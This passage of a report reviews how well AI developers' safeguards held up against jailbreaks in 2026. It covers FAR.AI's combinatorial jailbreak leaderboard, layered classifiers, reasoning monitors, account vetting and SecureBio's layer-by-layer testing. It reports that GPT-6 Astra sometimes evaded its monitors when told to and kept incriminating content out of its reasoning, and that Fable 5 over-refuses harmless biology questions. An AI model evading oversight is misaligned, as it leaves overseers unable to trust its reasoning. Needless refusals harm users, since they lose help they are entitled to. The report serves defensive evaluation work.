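Anthropic designed and ran those tests itself. The nonprofit FAR.AI has compared several companies' safeguards, using the same attacks on each. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as a role-play, a fake authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

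The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five areas. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per area, then retested those that worked on at least half of them, first on 24 more and finally on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. These were the results for the newest models tested, in July 2026:

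| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker interested only in hacking could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $24. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For the two stronger models, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in this way, if one exists.

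The expert combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. The two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and five areas. The weaknesses also depended on the subject. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

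The gap between the two groups is too large for measurement error to explain. However, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 300,000 among 100 million combinations. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. If they missed the same share for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to have a measured success rate of 75%.

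FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says they deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. Adaptive attackers have done better elsewhere. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that they eventually broke every frontier system they attacked, though the attacks had become much harder to develop. The systems he discusses, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, are older than the ones FAR.AI tested.

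The US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The model became available again on July 1, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

Another security ranking showed large differences between companies. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave recent flagship models security scores ranging from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, although their average capabilities were much closer.

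### What the minimal standard asks for

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. It requires a developer to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets harmful help with the five kinds of threat. It doesn't prescribe particular detectors, so a developer could meet it with one very good classifier.

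Separately, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers:

- monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal harmful intent even when the final answer is in code;
- probes on the model's activations;
- independent filters for prompts and responses that can decode common ciphers and take the earlier conversation into account;
- training that stops a user's instructions from overriding the developer's.

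They also advise testing combinations of jailbreaks, since a system that resists each technique alone may fail when an attacker uses several together.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Those tests concerned sabotage by the model rather than misuse by a customer, but they show that upgrading the protected model can weaken an unchanged detector.

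### Current layers, accounts and identity

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both combined trained refusals with classifiers and controlled access to their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's listed safeguards include refusals, classifiers that can act during a conversation, and later detection and disruption of threats. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations. OpenAI also monitors its own models internally for unauthorised actions, using a design similar to Anthropic's production system. SecurityWeek reports that activation classifiers in OpenAI's internal system inspect every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

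Fable 5's classifiers flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the less capable Opus 4.8 answers a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions in Fable 5's place.

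Google's published framework is mainly about process. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level of capability. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, general release requires a safety case (a reasoned argument that severe risks are acceptably low) and approval from a governance body. Google acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are still in development. ConductAtlas also reports that, in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google rated the model at the alert level for cyber capability but below the critical level. Google may therefore have seen less need for the strictest safeguards than OpenAI did with Astra.

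Account-level checks use information that a prompt or response doesn't contain. For example, an account's history may distinguish a network's defender from an attacker who sends the same request. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as high risk, and it monitors those users with more context. The stricter rule doesn't apply to harmless requests from other users.

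Account checks can also detect an attacker's search for a jailbreak. FAR.AI points out that attackers who keep trying may draw the attention of security staff. A prompt that gets past every content classifier may still come from an account that first sent 500 failed versions. An attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

Identity-based access handles the same ambiguity by giving vetted users more freedom. OpenAI limits Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers at first, and then to the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, lists "trust-based access" alongside safeguards in and around the model. Anthropic offers a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

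For these users, vetting therefore replaces some content detectors rather than adding to them. If an attacker steals a trusted account or a vetted employee turns malicious, fewer layers remain. A joint miss rate estimated for ordinary accounts would not apply to vetted ones. OpenAI does not report how many attacks its account-level measures stop, so outsiders cannot compare how much these measures add with how much another classifier would.

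### More layers or better classifiers?

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its first Constitutional Classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed multilayered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. But in a year developers can improve each classifier as well as add new ones. As part of its work, Anthropic replaced two classifiers with one that performed better.

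FAR.AI's test recorded only whether the final answer was harmful. When Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol resisted an attack, the cause might have been the model's own refusal, a probe, a prompt filter or several of these. The four companies' systems also differ in their models, training data, thresholds and policies, so four results can't isolate the effect of having more layers or a particular kind of layer. Google DeepMind has also developed probes for Gemini, as Kramár and colleagues describe, but FAR.AI doesn't say whether they were active in its test.

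Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest, weakly, that its outer layers stopped many of the attacks. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Sol refused only 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI presents these figures as a measure of the model's training. FAR.AI tested Sol with its production safeguards and found no universal jailbreak for cyber threats. But the two tests used different attacks, and a model that complies with 41% of requests on average may not comply with 75% for any single jailbreak.

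Strict thresholds are another possible explanation. All of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so a system that refused every question about biology would have earned a perfect score on that subject. Mowshowitz's complaint about Fable 5 suggests that it refuses or diverts many harmless questions. FAR.AI didn't compare the systems at equal rates of false refusals, which would be hard for an outside tester to do.

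Outside testers can learn more if the developer lets them switch layers off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent received requests for help evading companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. The system refused every request with production safeguards on, but the model refused only 2.1% with the biological classifiers off. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

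The complete system scored 100% before and after that repair, so a test of the whole system would not have revealed that one layer had almost stopped working, leaving the classifiers as the only protection against these requests. SecureBio notes that a jailbreak might bypass the classifiers, or that OpenAI might disable them for trusted users.

Even this test doesn't show how much the two layers overlap, because each stopped every request after the repair. Measuring the overlap would require stronger attacks, as it would for the guard model on Vicuna.

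Such tests would also need to use the deployed software, because some failures don't depend on what the detectors can recognise. Anthropic found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. If a bug stops an exchange from reaching any of the detectors, they all miss it, even if their errors were unrelated in the laboratory.
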